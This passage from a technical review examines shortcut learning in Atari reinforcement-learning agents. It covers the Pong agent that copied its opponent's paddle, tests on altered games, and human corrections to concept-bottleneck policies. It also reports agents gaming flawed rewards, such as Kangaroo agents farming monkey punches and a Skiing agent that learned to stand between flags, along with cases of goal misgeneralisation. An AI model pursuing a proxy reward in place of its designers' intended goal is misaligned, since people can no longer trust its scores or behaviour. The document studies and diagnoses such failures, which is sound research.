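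The bottleneck agent trained with PPO won 99.1% of its games on a 7×7 board, and the unrestricted agent won 98.5%. This comparison is weak evidence about how much a bottleneck reduces performance, because the opponent was so easy to beat that a policy whose output didn't depend on the board won 97.2% of its games. When the study applied the same method to the Atari game Breakout, the bottleneck agents played no better than random. A cluster number has only 64 possible values, while a Breakout player has to keep track of the ball's position and direction as well as the paddle. The clusters also group frames by how similar their features are, not by which action is best, so a single cluster can contain frames that call for opposite moves.

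## Tests that expose shortcuts by altering the game

An agent's score on its training game shows how well it plays, but not which cues it uses. Some cues predict the right action throughout training even though they have little to do with the task. An agent that relies on such a cue keeps its score until the cue changes, so researchers can find the shortcut only by reading the policy or by altering the game. Delfosse and colleagues did both in Pong.

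### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The researchers first trained SCoBots on Pong without removing any concepts. These agents played well, and the neural version scored 17.2 on average. The researchers then traced individual decisions through the distilled trees, which reach an action after at most seven tests. In Skiing, one agent sensibly steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag of the gate was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

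The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay. To measure how closely, the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 means that the two heights always rise and fall in exact proportion.

With a correlation this high, an agent that copies the opponent's vertical position will usually return the ball. If the ball's vertical position is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Predicting it from the opponent's position then leaves a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels, which is a quarter of the paddle's height.

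The random agent rarely returned the ball, so the correlation was measured in a game with short rallies. It must be lower when the agent plays well, because the agent scores only when the opponent misses. But the opponent misses when the ball is moving away from the agent, and a wrong reading then does the agent little harm.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent tracked the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle more reliable to follow. That explanation fits pixel-based agents better than SCoBots, which got object positions from the console's memory. The two cues may also have earned nearly the same return in training, so that chance differences in learning decided which one the agent used.

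### Why importance maps looked reassuring

Researchers often check pixel-based agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for PPO agents and for agents trained with DQN, an older method that picks the action with the highest learned Q-value. In Pong, the maps highlighted all three moving objects: the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent. This seems sensible, since a good player watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it.

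A map shows where the important pixels are but not how the agent uses them. An agent that copies its opponent's height also needs to see both paddles, so its map would highlight them too. The maps correctly included the opponent, but they gave no way to tell the two explanations apart. A decision tree does, because each of its tests is on a named quantity. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary by the research group behind SCoBots, concludes that "Heatmaps are not enough."

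### Hiding and freezing the opponent

The researchers confirmed the shortcut with two altered versions of Pong from HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The agents had trained only on the original game.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 100 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 160. In the original game, the opponent follows the ball to about 160, so an agent that copies the opponent's height ends up in the right place. In LazyEnemy, the opponent's paddle stays at 100, so the agent stays there too and misses the ball by 60 pixels.

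On NoEnemy, the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots that still had the opponent in their concept list fell to the level of random play, losing nearly every point. So did several DQN agents. One had completely outplayed its opponent in the original game but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

Later tests ran six pixel-based agents on LazyEnemy. A PPO agent that won the original game by 18 points lost to the lazy opponent by 15. The scores of four others fell by 18 to 37 points. The exception was an agent trained with IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. It was one of the weaker players in the original game, with a score of 9, but it still scored 6 against the lazy opponent.

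### What the bottleneck contributed

The concept bottleneck made the shortcut visible. Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the most heavily studied Atari games. They noticed it because the distance between the paddles appeared by name in the tree, and they knew enough about Pong to find that odd. The readable action selector mattered as much as the concepts, because a network with 64 units per layer could have used the same distance without anyone noticing.

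The bottleneck did not prevent the shortcut. The SCoBots' list of concepts included the ball's position and its distance from their own paddle, as well as the distance between the paddles. Training selects among these concepts by return alone, and using the distance between the paddles worked even though it was the wrong concept, so a person has to decide to exclude the opponent from the list.

The tree also couldn't show what the pixel-based agents were doing, because it was distilled from a SCoBot and an agent that learns from images might have found some other cue. Only the altered games show that the pixel-based agents depend on the opponent too, and this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the SCoBots. A pixel-based agent that fails on NoEnemy needs the opponent on the screen, but it may not be copying the opponent's height.

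The altered games also strengthened the case against the SCoBots. A distilled tree only approximates the network it came from, and one path through it explains only one kind of frame. The drop to random play showed that the comparison between the paddles mattered in more than a few decisions.

### Could it just be an unfamiliar screen?

Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. An agent that has never seen Pong without an opponent may behave strangely only because the picture is new. If so, its failure on NoEnemy isn't evidence of a shortcut. Concept agents can have the same problem, because a missing opponent leaves a gap in the concept list, and the value that fills it may have been rare in training.

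LazyEnemy partly addresses this objection because every object stays on the screen and looks the same as before. Only the combination of positions is new, since in the original game the opponent is rarely far from the ball's height while the ball is moving toward the agent. A network that used the ball would probably not fail. But new combinations of familiar values are also a distribution shift, so the objection still partly applies.

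A more general reply is to test agents on changes that make the game easier. If people who learned the original game do at least as well on the altered one, the change can't have removed anything a sensible player needs. An agent that fails on the altered game has learned something narrower than how to play the game. The Darmstadt group based its larger set of tests in 2025 on this idea.

An agent's failure on an easier game doesn't show which cue it relied on. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In one altered version, the paddle and ball are red and nothing else changes, yet a PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. The agent probably lost track of the ball because the ball's shade had changed in the greyscale image. The exact shade was a shortcut in a broad sense, but it was a shortcut for finding the ball, not for deciding how to play.

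A better test would predict the agent's mistakes as well as how many points it loses. In LazyEnemy, an agent that copies its opponent should stop its paddle next to the frozen opponent, while a confused agent should wander, though both score about the same. Readable policies help because researchers can read the prediction from the tree before the test.

### The same test on seventeen games

The 2025 tests used 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most make a game easier or change only how it looks. For example, the cars in Freeway stop, so the player can walk a chicken across the road without dodging traffic, and Kangaroo has its dangers removed. The agents played 30 episodes of each version with sticky actions, and the researchers averaged the middle half of the scores so that a few unusual games would not distort the result.

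Six of the agents were pixel-based and had trained for 200 million frames of the original games, about 926 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second. They were PPO, DQN, IMPALA and three relatives of DQN. C51 predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of an average, MDQN adds a term that rewards less predictable play, and i-DQN learns several successive Q-value estimates at once. The table gives their scores on three of the games.

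| Agent | Pong | Lazy opponent | Freeway | Cars stopped | Breakout | Red paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 | 123 | 4 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 | 41 | 2 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 | 391 | 4 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 | 259 | 8 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0 | 284 | 15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 | 303 | 76 |

Four of the six agents never or almost never got the chicken across the road when the cars were stationary. They had presumably learned to time their steps by the traffic, and stationary cars gave them no signal to go. The IMPALA agent scored slightly higher than before, as a person would expect to.

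IMPALA did best overall, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the researchers' comparison with people, and the other algorithms lost more. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's smoother updates and how it collects experience may explain the difference, though they didn't test this. Most of the agents were ready-made models from several public collections, so their training set-ups may have differed in other ways too.

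#### How people did

To check that the changes were easy, the researchers recruited 134 non-experts, with at least eight for each of the 15 games. Each person practised the original game, played it for a score, and then played one altered version. The researchers averaged the middle half of each person's scores to limit the effect of a single lapse of attention, then averaged across people.

Human players' scores rose sharply on 11 games and noticeably on two more, but fell slightly on BankHeist and clearly on MsPacman. In the altered BankHeist, each robbery earns more points but police cars chase the player constantly, so the change isn't purely a simplification. In MsPacman the maze changed, and the researchers think players were tired or had memorised a safe route that no longer existed. Even in MsPacman, people lost less than any of the pixel-based agents.

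These results are good evidence that the altered games are playable and mostly easier. The comparison with the agents is weaker. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the gain may come from practice, and there were only about nine people per game. People also already know that a parked car is harmless, while an agent trained only among moving cars has had no chance to learn it. The tests show that the agents lack this kind of knowledge, which is the researchers' point, but not whether an agent with the same training could reasonably have acquired it.

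Some of the changes also change how many points are available. One version of Seaquest removes the enemies, which players shoot for a large share of their points. All six pixel-based agents lost most of their score there, and C51's fell from more than 123,000 to 0. Even a perfect player would lose some points in this version, so a raw drop in score is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it is in Pong, where the rules for winning a point stay the same.

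#### How the concept agents did

The tests also included agents that received information about objects instead of raw images. Some saw simplified pictures showing only the outlines or positions of objects, some received lists of object positions, and some were SCoBots. All were trained with PPO.

Changes of colour barely affected the concept agents, because their inputs don't depend on the colour of objects such as paddles. SCoBots with decision trees did much better than the pixel-based PPO agent, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

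By contrast, most changes to the rules of play greatly reduced the performance of every type of object-based agent. This result is more informative about shortcuts because these agents never see the picture, so an unfamiliar picture can't be the cause. The agents had learned habits that depended on how objects normally move, such as an opponent following the ball. Named concepts make such habits easier to find, but don't stop agents from forming them.

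The comparison has limits. The agents that saw simplified pictures trained for 40 million frames, while the pixel-based agents trained for 200 million. The group that built SCoBots also built the altered games and ran these tests. An undated TU Darmstadt summary lists the work as under review.

### Relative drops and absolute scores

The researchers measure robustness by the relative change in score. They subtract the score of random play from both results and divide the difference by the original one:

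change = (altered score − original score) / original score

A change of 0% means the agent plays as well as before, and −100% means it plays no better than random. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent fell from 38.7 points above random to 5.7, a change of −85%. The IMPALA agent fell from 29.7 to 26.7, a change of −10%.

The agent with the smaller drop isn't always the better player. In a version of Space Invaders with the shields moved slightly, PPO's score fell from 1,406 to 1,158 and IMPALA's from 11,514 to 8,252. Without subtracting the small score of random play, these are losses of 18% for PPO and 28% for IMPALA. PPO is more robust by this measure, but IMPALA still scores about seven times as much after the change.

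The same arithmetic matters more for concept agents because some of them start from a low score. In the study by Delfosse and colleagues, the SCoBot trees scored 692 on Seaquest, which is only about 3 on the human-normalised scale. An agent at that level could keep every point in an altered game and still play very badly. If a tree fell from a normalised score of 30 to 24 and a pixel-based agent fell from 300 to 120, the tree would lose 20% and the pixel-based agent 60%, but only the pixel-based agent would still play above the human reference.

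So it is consistent that the SCoBot trees held up well in relative terms while only IMPALA, a pixel-based method, stayed above human level on average. The relative drop better measures how much an agent relies on cues that the change removed, while the absolute score is more useful for choosing an agent for the altered game.

An agent can also score above human level on average while failing completely in several games. IMPALA's agent scored 0 on the altered versions of BankHeist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, but its score on Asterix rose from 3,543 to about 240,000 when the main character was changed.

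### Goal misgeneralisation

The Pong shortcut resembles a wider problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Delfosse and colleagues compare their finding with an experiment by di Langosco and colleagues (2022) on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still went to the end.

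Those agents could not have learned the difference, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level. Similarly, following the ball and following the opponent earn almost the same return in Pong. More training on the same levels would not help. Designers can add situations in which the two goals earn different rewards, or find out which goal the agent has learned and correct it.

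The CoinRun agent still ran and jumped competently, so observers could see what goal it was pursuing, but the Pong agents lost without making their goal clear. An agent whose paddle tracks the frozen opponent exactly has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose paddle moves at random has lost the skill itself. The tree supports the first explanation for SCoBots, but the pixel-based agents' scores are consistent with either.

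In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to stay there and punch. Unlike in Pong, the fault lies in the reward, and the agents would keep doing this in the unaltered game. In the study by Delfosse and colleagues, pixel-based agents and unguided SCoBots scored relatively well without completing the level, so their scores hid the problem. When the 2025 tests removed the dangers from Kangaroo, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0, even though nothing blocked its way to the child.

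## Experiments in which people correct the policy

Altered games can expose a shortcut but don't remove it. People can correct a concept bottleneck policy in three ways. They can delete concepts before training, called pruning, so that the action selector never receives them. They can add a reward computed from concept values, so that training favours behaviour the game itself doesn't reward. They can also replace a wrong concept value with the right one while the trained agent is acting. Pruning and added rewards require a new training run, while replacing concept values at test time doesn't change the trained network.

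Delfosse and colleagues tested pruning and extra rewards on their SCoBots, and call the resulting agents "guided". The table gives average scores on the v5 versions of four games.

| Game | Main changes in the guided agent | Unguided | Guided | Pixel-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent deleted | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | past positions and speeds deleted | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Kangaroo | actions deleted, reward for progress added | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
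| Skiing | rewards for steering and speed added | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |

### Removing concepts before training

In Pong, for example, a SCoBots user can delete an object such as the score display, a property such as colour, or the vertical distance between a particular pair of objects. They can also delete joystick actions that have no effect.

To repair the Pong agent that followed its opponent instead of the ball, the researchers deleted the opponent. In the normal game, the guided agents scored 17.5 and the unguided ones 17.2, a difference much smaller than the spread of either group (1.8 and 1.9). In NoEnemy, where the unguided agents played no better than random, the guided agents could still play. The correction therefore removed the shortcut without measurably lowering the score in the normal game.

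The NoEnemy result is unsurprising because that version only hides the opponent, whose position the guided agent never receives in either game. The agent's inputs are the same in both, so its skill has to carry over. The 17.5 result is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn to win without knowing where its opponent is.

Pruning also cut the average training time from about 12.5 hours per game for the unguided agents to about 7.5 for the guided ones. On Seaquest, which has many objects, the time fell from 25 hours to 9 because the program had far fewer relations to compute.

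In Boxing, pruning lowered the score by 28 points, to below the pixel-based agent's. The researchers kept the boxers' current positions and the distances between them, but deleted their previous positions, speeds and velocities. The score probably fell because the agent could no longer tell whether its opponent was approaching or backing away. Ye and colleagues gave their Boxing agent positions from two successive frames, and with true values it scored 86.05, though under a different training set-up. Grandien and colleagues' own concept selection made the rules work in Pong but also lowered the Boxing score.

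Guided agents had a higher average than unguided ones on four of the nine games (Bowling, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing), a lower average on two (Boxing and Tennis), and about the same average on three (Asterix, Freeway and Pong). Pruning is limited by the pruner's knowledge of the game. It can also lead an agent to rely on a different cue, as when Grupen's cooking agents lost one cue about their teammates and came to rely on another. Pruned agents therefore need to be tested again on altered games.

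### Adding a reward built from concepts

A concept-based reward is a weighted sum of concept values that the program adds to the game's own reward at each step:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ + …

Each g is a concept value, such as a distance, and each α is a weight that a person chooses. A positive weight encourages the agent to increase the value, and a negative weight encourages it to decrease the value.

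Such a reward can help even when the game's own reward is sound, because that reward may be rare. In Pong, only about 6 of the paddle's 156 positions produce the edge shots that usually win a point, and the opponent returns about 22% of those. An untrained agent therefore wins a point on about 6/156 × 0.78, or 3%, of its attempts. At about 60 steps per attempt, it should take roughly 2,000 steps to get its first reward, and a random agent took 2,230 in the researchers' test. With an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, a starting agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps. Delfosse and colleagues also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, so the extra reward was a second way to remove the shortcut.

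#### Kangaroo

To draw the Kangaroo agent away from punching monkeys, the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code uses the player's height on the screen to determine which floor she is on. It gives one point for each pixel she moves in the correct direction for that floor (right on the lowest floor, left on the next, and so on) and a fifth of a point for each pixel she climbs, so climbing the 48 pixels between floors earns 9.6 points. Walking back cancels the gain, so the agent can't collect the reward by pacing back and forth.

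The guided agents completed the level every time, while the unguided and pixel-based agents did not complete it. The guided agents also scored higher in the game, and the spread of their scores fell from 1,332 to 218. But the researchers also pruned several kinds of concept and deleted ten of the 18 actions, including every one that combines a punch with a movement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward.

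#### Skiing

In Skiing, the goal is to get down the slope quickly while passing between pairs of flags. The game subtracts three to seven points per step for elapsed time but accounts for the flags only at the end of the run, so an agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves affected the final reward. The unguided SCoBots never solved this and did worse than random play.

The researchers' first correction also failed. They rewarded the agent for staying close to both of the next flags, and it learned to stop between them. Standing still there kept the distance at its best value, while skiing on to the next gate would have made it worse. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the guided agents scored −6,530 on average. With random play at −17,098 and the human reference at −4,336, the normalised score is

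100 × (−6,530 + 17,098) / (−4,336 + 17,098) ≈ 83

compared with about −46 for the unguided agents. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores. The spread of the guided agents is about 26 normalised points, so the data are compatible with that, although the average is lower. The unguided SCoBots and the pixel-based agents have exactly the same average and the same spread, which suggests that both had settled into the same few dead-end behaviours.

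Kangaroo and Skiing need different kinds of extra reward. Delfosse and colleagues cite Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved that some extra rewards can never change which policy is best. These rewards are based on the change in some measure of progress, so the agent loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward. Such a reward is enough for Skiing, where the game already rewards the right behaviour but too late for the agent to learn from it. In Kangaroo, if punching monkeys is the best policy under the game's own reward, such a reward can only hide the problem by making the climb easier to learn, and a lasting correction has to outweigh the points for punching.

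### When the game score measures the wrong thing

The performance cost in this field is a difference in game score, so flaws in a game's reward can distort it. On Kangaroo, the pixel-based agent of Delfosse and colleagues scored 13,297 on v4 (444 when normalised), while the guided concept agent scored 4,050 on v5 (134), a gap of 310 normalised points. But a pixel-based agent with a very similar score (13,525) fell to 0 in the later Darmstadt tests when the dangers were removed, so it had probably earned its points by fighting rather than climbing. If the first pixel-based agent did the same, much of the gap consists of points that the correction was supposed to take away.

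The argument does not apply to every result. The two Kangaroo scores come from different versions of the game, and on v5 the guided agent outscored both of the others, so there was no loss to explain. In Boxing, the score counts landed punches, which is the goal of the game, so the 28 points lost to pruning are a real loss.

Tennis may be another game in which agents scored well despite playing poorly. The guided agents scored 0.0 with a spread of 0.0, as they would if they never let a point finish. This normalises to about 154 because the human reference is −8.3. Telling a good correction from a bad one therefore requires a direct measure of the goal as well as the score. Of the nine games, only Kangaroo had such a measure, the rate of completed levels.

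### Giving the same corrections to a pixel-based agent

An extra reward affects only training, so the program can compute it from the console's memory and give it to any agent, including one that sees only pixels. Delfosse and colleagues gave their extra rewards only to SCoBots, so the Skiing scores of −6,530 and −23,004 come from agents that differ in both type and reward.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained a pixel-based PPO agent on Skiing with an adapted reward, because they too consider the game's own reward ill-defined. It scored −3,204, or about 109 when normalised, which beats the human reference. The guided SCoBots scored about 129 normalised points higher than the uncorrected pixel-based agent, but about 26 points lower than this corrected one. The comparison with the corrected agent is rough, since that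 agent trained for 40 million frames instead of 20 million, played its test games without sticky actions, and had its best and worst quarters of episodes left out of the average. It is still strong evidence that the reward, not the bottleneck, produced most of the gain in Skiing.

That study mainly tested a correction to the image itself. The method, OCCAM, finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else before the image reaches an ordinary pixel-based network. Blüml and colleagues tried four kinds of mask, which kept the objects' appearance, replaced each object with a white box, gave each class of object its own shade, or put each class in a separate image. For comparison, they trained an agent on a plain list of object properties. All the agents trained on the original Pong and scored a perfect 21 there.

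| Input to the agent | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects with their appearance | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| One shade per class | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| One image per class | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The masked agents could still see the opponent during training, but they depended on it much less than the agent with the full image. The agent with the list lost nearly every point in both altered games, like the unguided SCoBots. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing Pong's shortcut doesn't require a symbolic method. Their explanation is that an image network processes neighbouring pixels together, and the ball touches the paddle while the opponent is always on the far side of the screen. The numbers in a list aren't arranged by how close the objects are to each other.

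Part of the masks' advantage could be luck, since the study used three training runs per input. The 95% confidence interval for the white-box agents' score against the lazy opponent runs from −2 to 20. Scores also vary widely among ordinary pixel-based agents. In the same study, an unmasked C51 agent scored 18 against the lazy opponent, while the C51 agent in the later Darmstadt tests lost by 13.

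Masks also fail in the same ways as pruning. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, the masks delete the river banks. The masked agents matched the full-image agent in the normal game, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. With a straight channel in place of the river, the masked agents kept only 33% to 37% of their scores, while the full-image agent kept 85%. In Freeway with the cars stopped, all the masked agents and the full-image agent did badly.

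Masking shows that people can remove a shortcut from a pixel-based agent, but not that they can choose which shortcut to remove. OCCAM's masks keep every object, and they happened to steer the network towards the ball. Matching the SCoBots correction exactly would mean blanking out only the opponent. People can also train the agent on the altered games. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which pixel-based agents, once trained on an altered version, did as well on it as on the original. But someone has to know about the shortcut before they can build the altered game, and in Pong the SCoBots' decision tree revealed it.

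### Fixing concept values while the agent acts

Correcting a concept at test time is useful when the concept predictor has made a mistake but the action selector is sound. In a DoorKey example from Ye and colleagues, correcting a single concept, whether the door is open, was enough to change the agent's next move to the right one.

To measure the effect, they took trained LICORICE agents and damaged the concept values on purpose. In CartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each value. In three tasks with discrete concepts, they changed each value with a probability of 20%. This is severe damage. The pole's angle never goes beyond about 0.21 radians, so the noise often hides which way the pole is leaning. At a 20% error rate, all twelve DoorKey concepts would be right in only 0.8¹², or about 7%, of frames. The researchers then repaired the concepts in order:

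1. They corrected each concept on its own and recorded how much the return improved.
2. They ranked the concepts by that improvement.
3. They corrected the best concept, then the best two, and so on until every value was right.

Return fell sharply with the noise and recovered as more concepts were corrected. This confirms that the action selector uses the concepts. It is weak evidence that corrections would help in practice, because the researchers added the errors themselves, and removing them returns the agent to roughly the conditions it trained under. The ranking also requires playing many games with access to the true values, which a person correcting a live agent could not do.

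*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* tests corrections to the predictors' own errors, which Raman and colleagues deliberately made common. In every task but CartPole, they trained the predictors for one pass through the data instead of 25 and cut the policies' training short. A simulated user then corrected a random half of the concepts. After these corrections, agents whose concepts came from the DRS algorithm outperformed agents with any other set of concepts by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

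These percentages compare one set of concepts with another after both have had the same help, so they don't measure the benefit of correcting. Raman and colleagues also report that benefit for CartPole, where correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by 7% and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. The differences in Pong and Boxing are tiny. On the study's scale, 4% in Pong is at most about 1.6 game points, and 0.5% in Boxing is at most half a point.

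The study also offers a proof that a better set of concepts stays better however many of them a person corrects. The proof assumes that, when concept values are correct, a set with a smaller or equal abstraction error ε always earns at least as much return. Two sets with the same ε would then have to earn the same return. This fails even in the small ring of four states, where "divisible by 3" and "state number above 2" both have an ε of 1.9 but their best average returns are 9.07 and about 7. The proof also assumes that the ranking of two sets doesn't depend on how accurate the values are, but in Pong the DRS concepts did poorly with true values and well with predicted ones. DRS-log, which takes prediction errors into account, sometimes did worse after corrections because it had chosen concepts to suit the original error rates.

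The most convincing gain from test-time corrections is still in the robot tag games of Zabounidis and colleagues, where the hard agent's wins rose from 5 to 19 out of 20. The errors there came from moving the agents from simulation to real robots, not from added noise or shortened training.

A person could make few of these corrections by hand. The DRS agents in Pong use 57 concepts, a quarter of the 228 candidates, so correcting half of them means checking about 28 values at every decision. At fifteen decisions per second, a common rate for Atari agents, that is more than 400 values per second. A person could more plausibly make corrections in the insulin simulator, where the agent acts once every five simulated minutes, but the predictors there made no errors.

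### Who made the corrections

In all of these experiments, the corrections came from the researchers or from a program that knew the right answers. Delfosse and colleagues pruned the concepts that they themselves considered unimportant, and state that their study involved no human participants. Their Kangaroo reward contains the spacing of the floors in pixels and the direction to walk on each one. Writing it required knowledge of the game's layout and of the program that extracts the objects, which a casual player would not have. Even with this expertise, their corrections produced a skier that stopped between the flags and a boxer that lost 28 points.

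In the two studies with outside participants, Kohler and colleagues had practitioners rate how readable four policies looked, and the Darmstadt group had people play the altered games. Neither study gave participants a faulty agent to repair.

In a direct test, researchers could plant a known fault in some agents and leave others without one. One group of participants would see each agent's concepts and decision tree, and another would see only recordings of its play. The researchers could then count how many faults each group found and how often it reported one that wasn't there. They could also retrain the agents with the participants' corrections and measure the return on both the original and the altered game. That would show how often a correction repairs an agent, as in Pong, and how often it makes the agent worse, as in Boxing.
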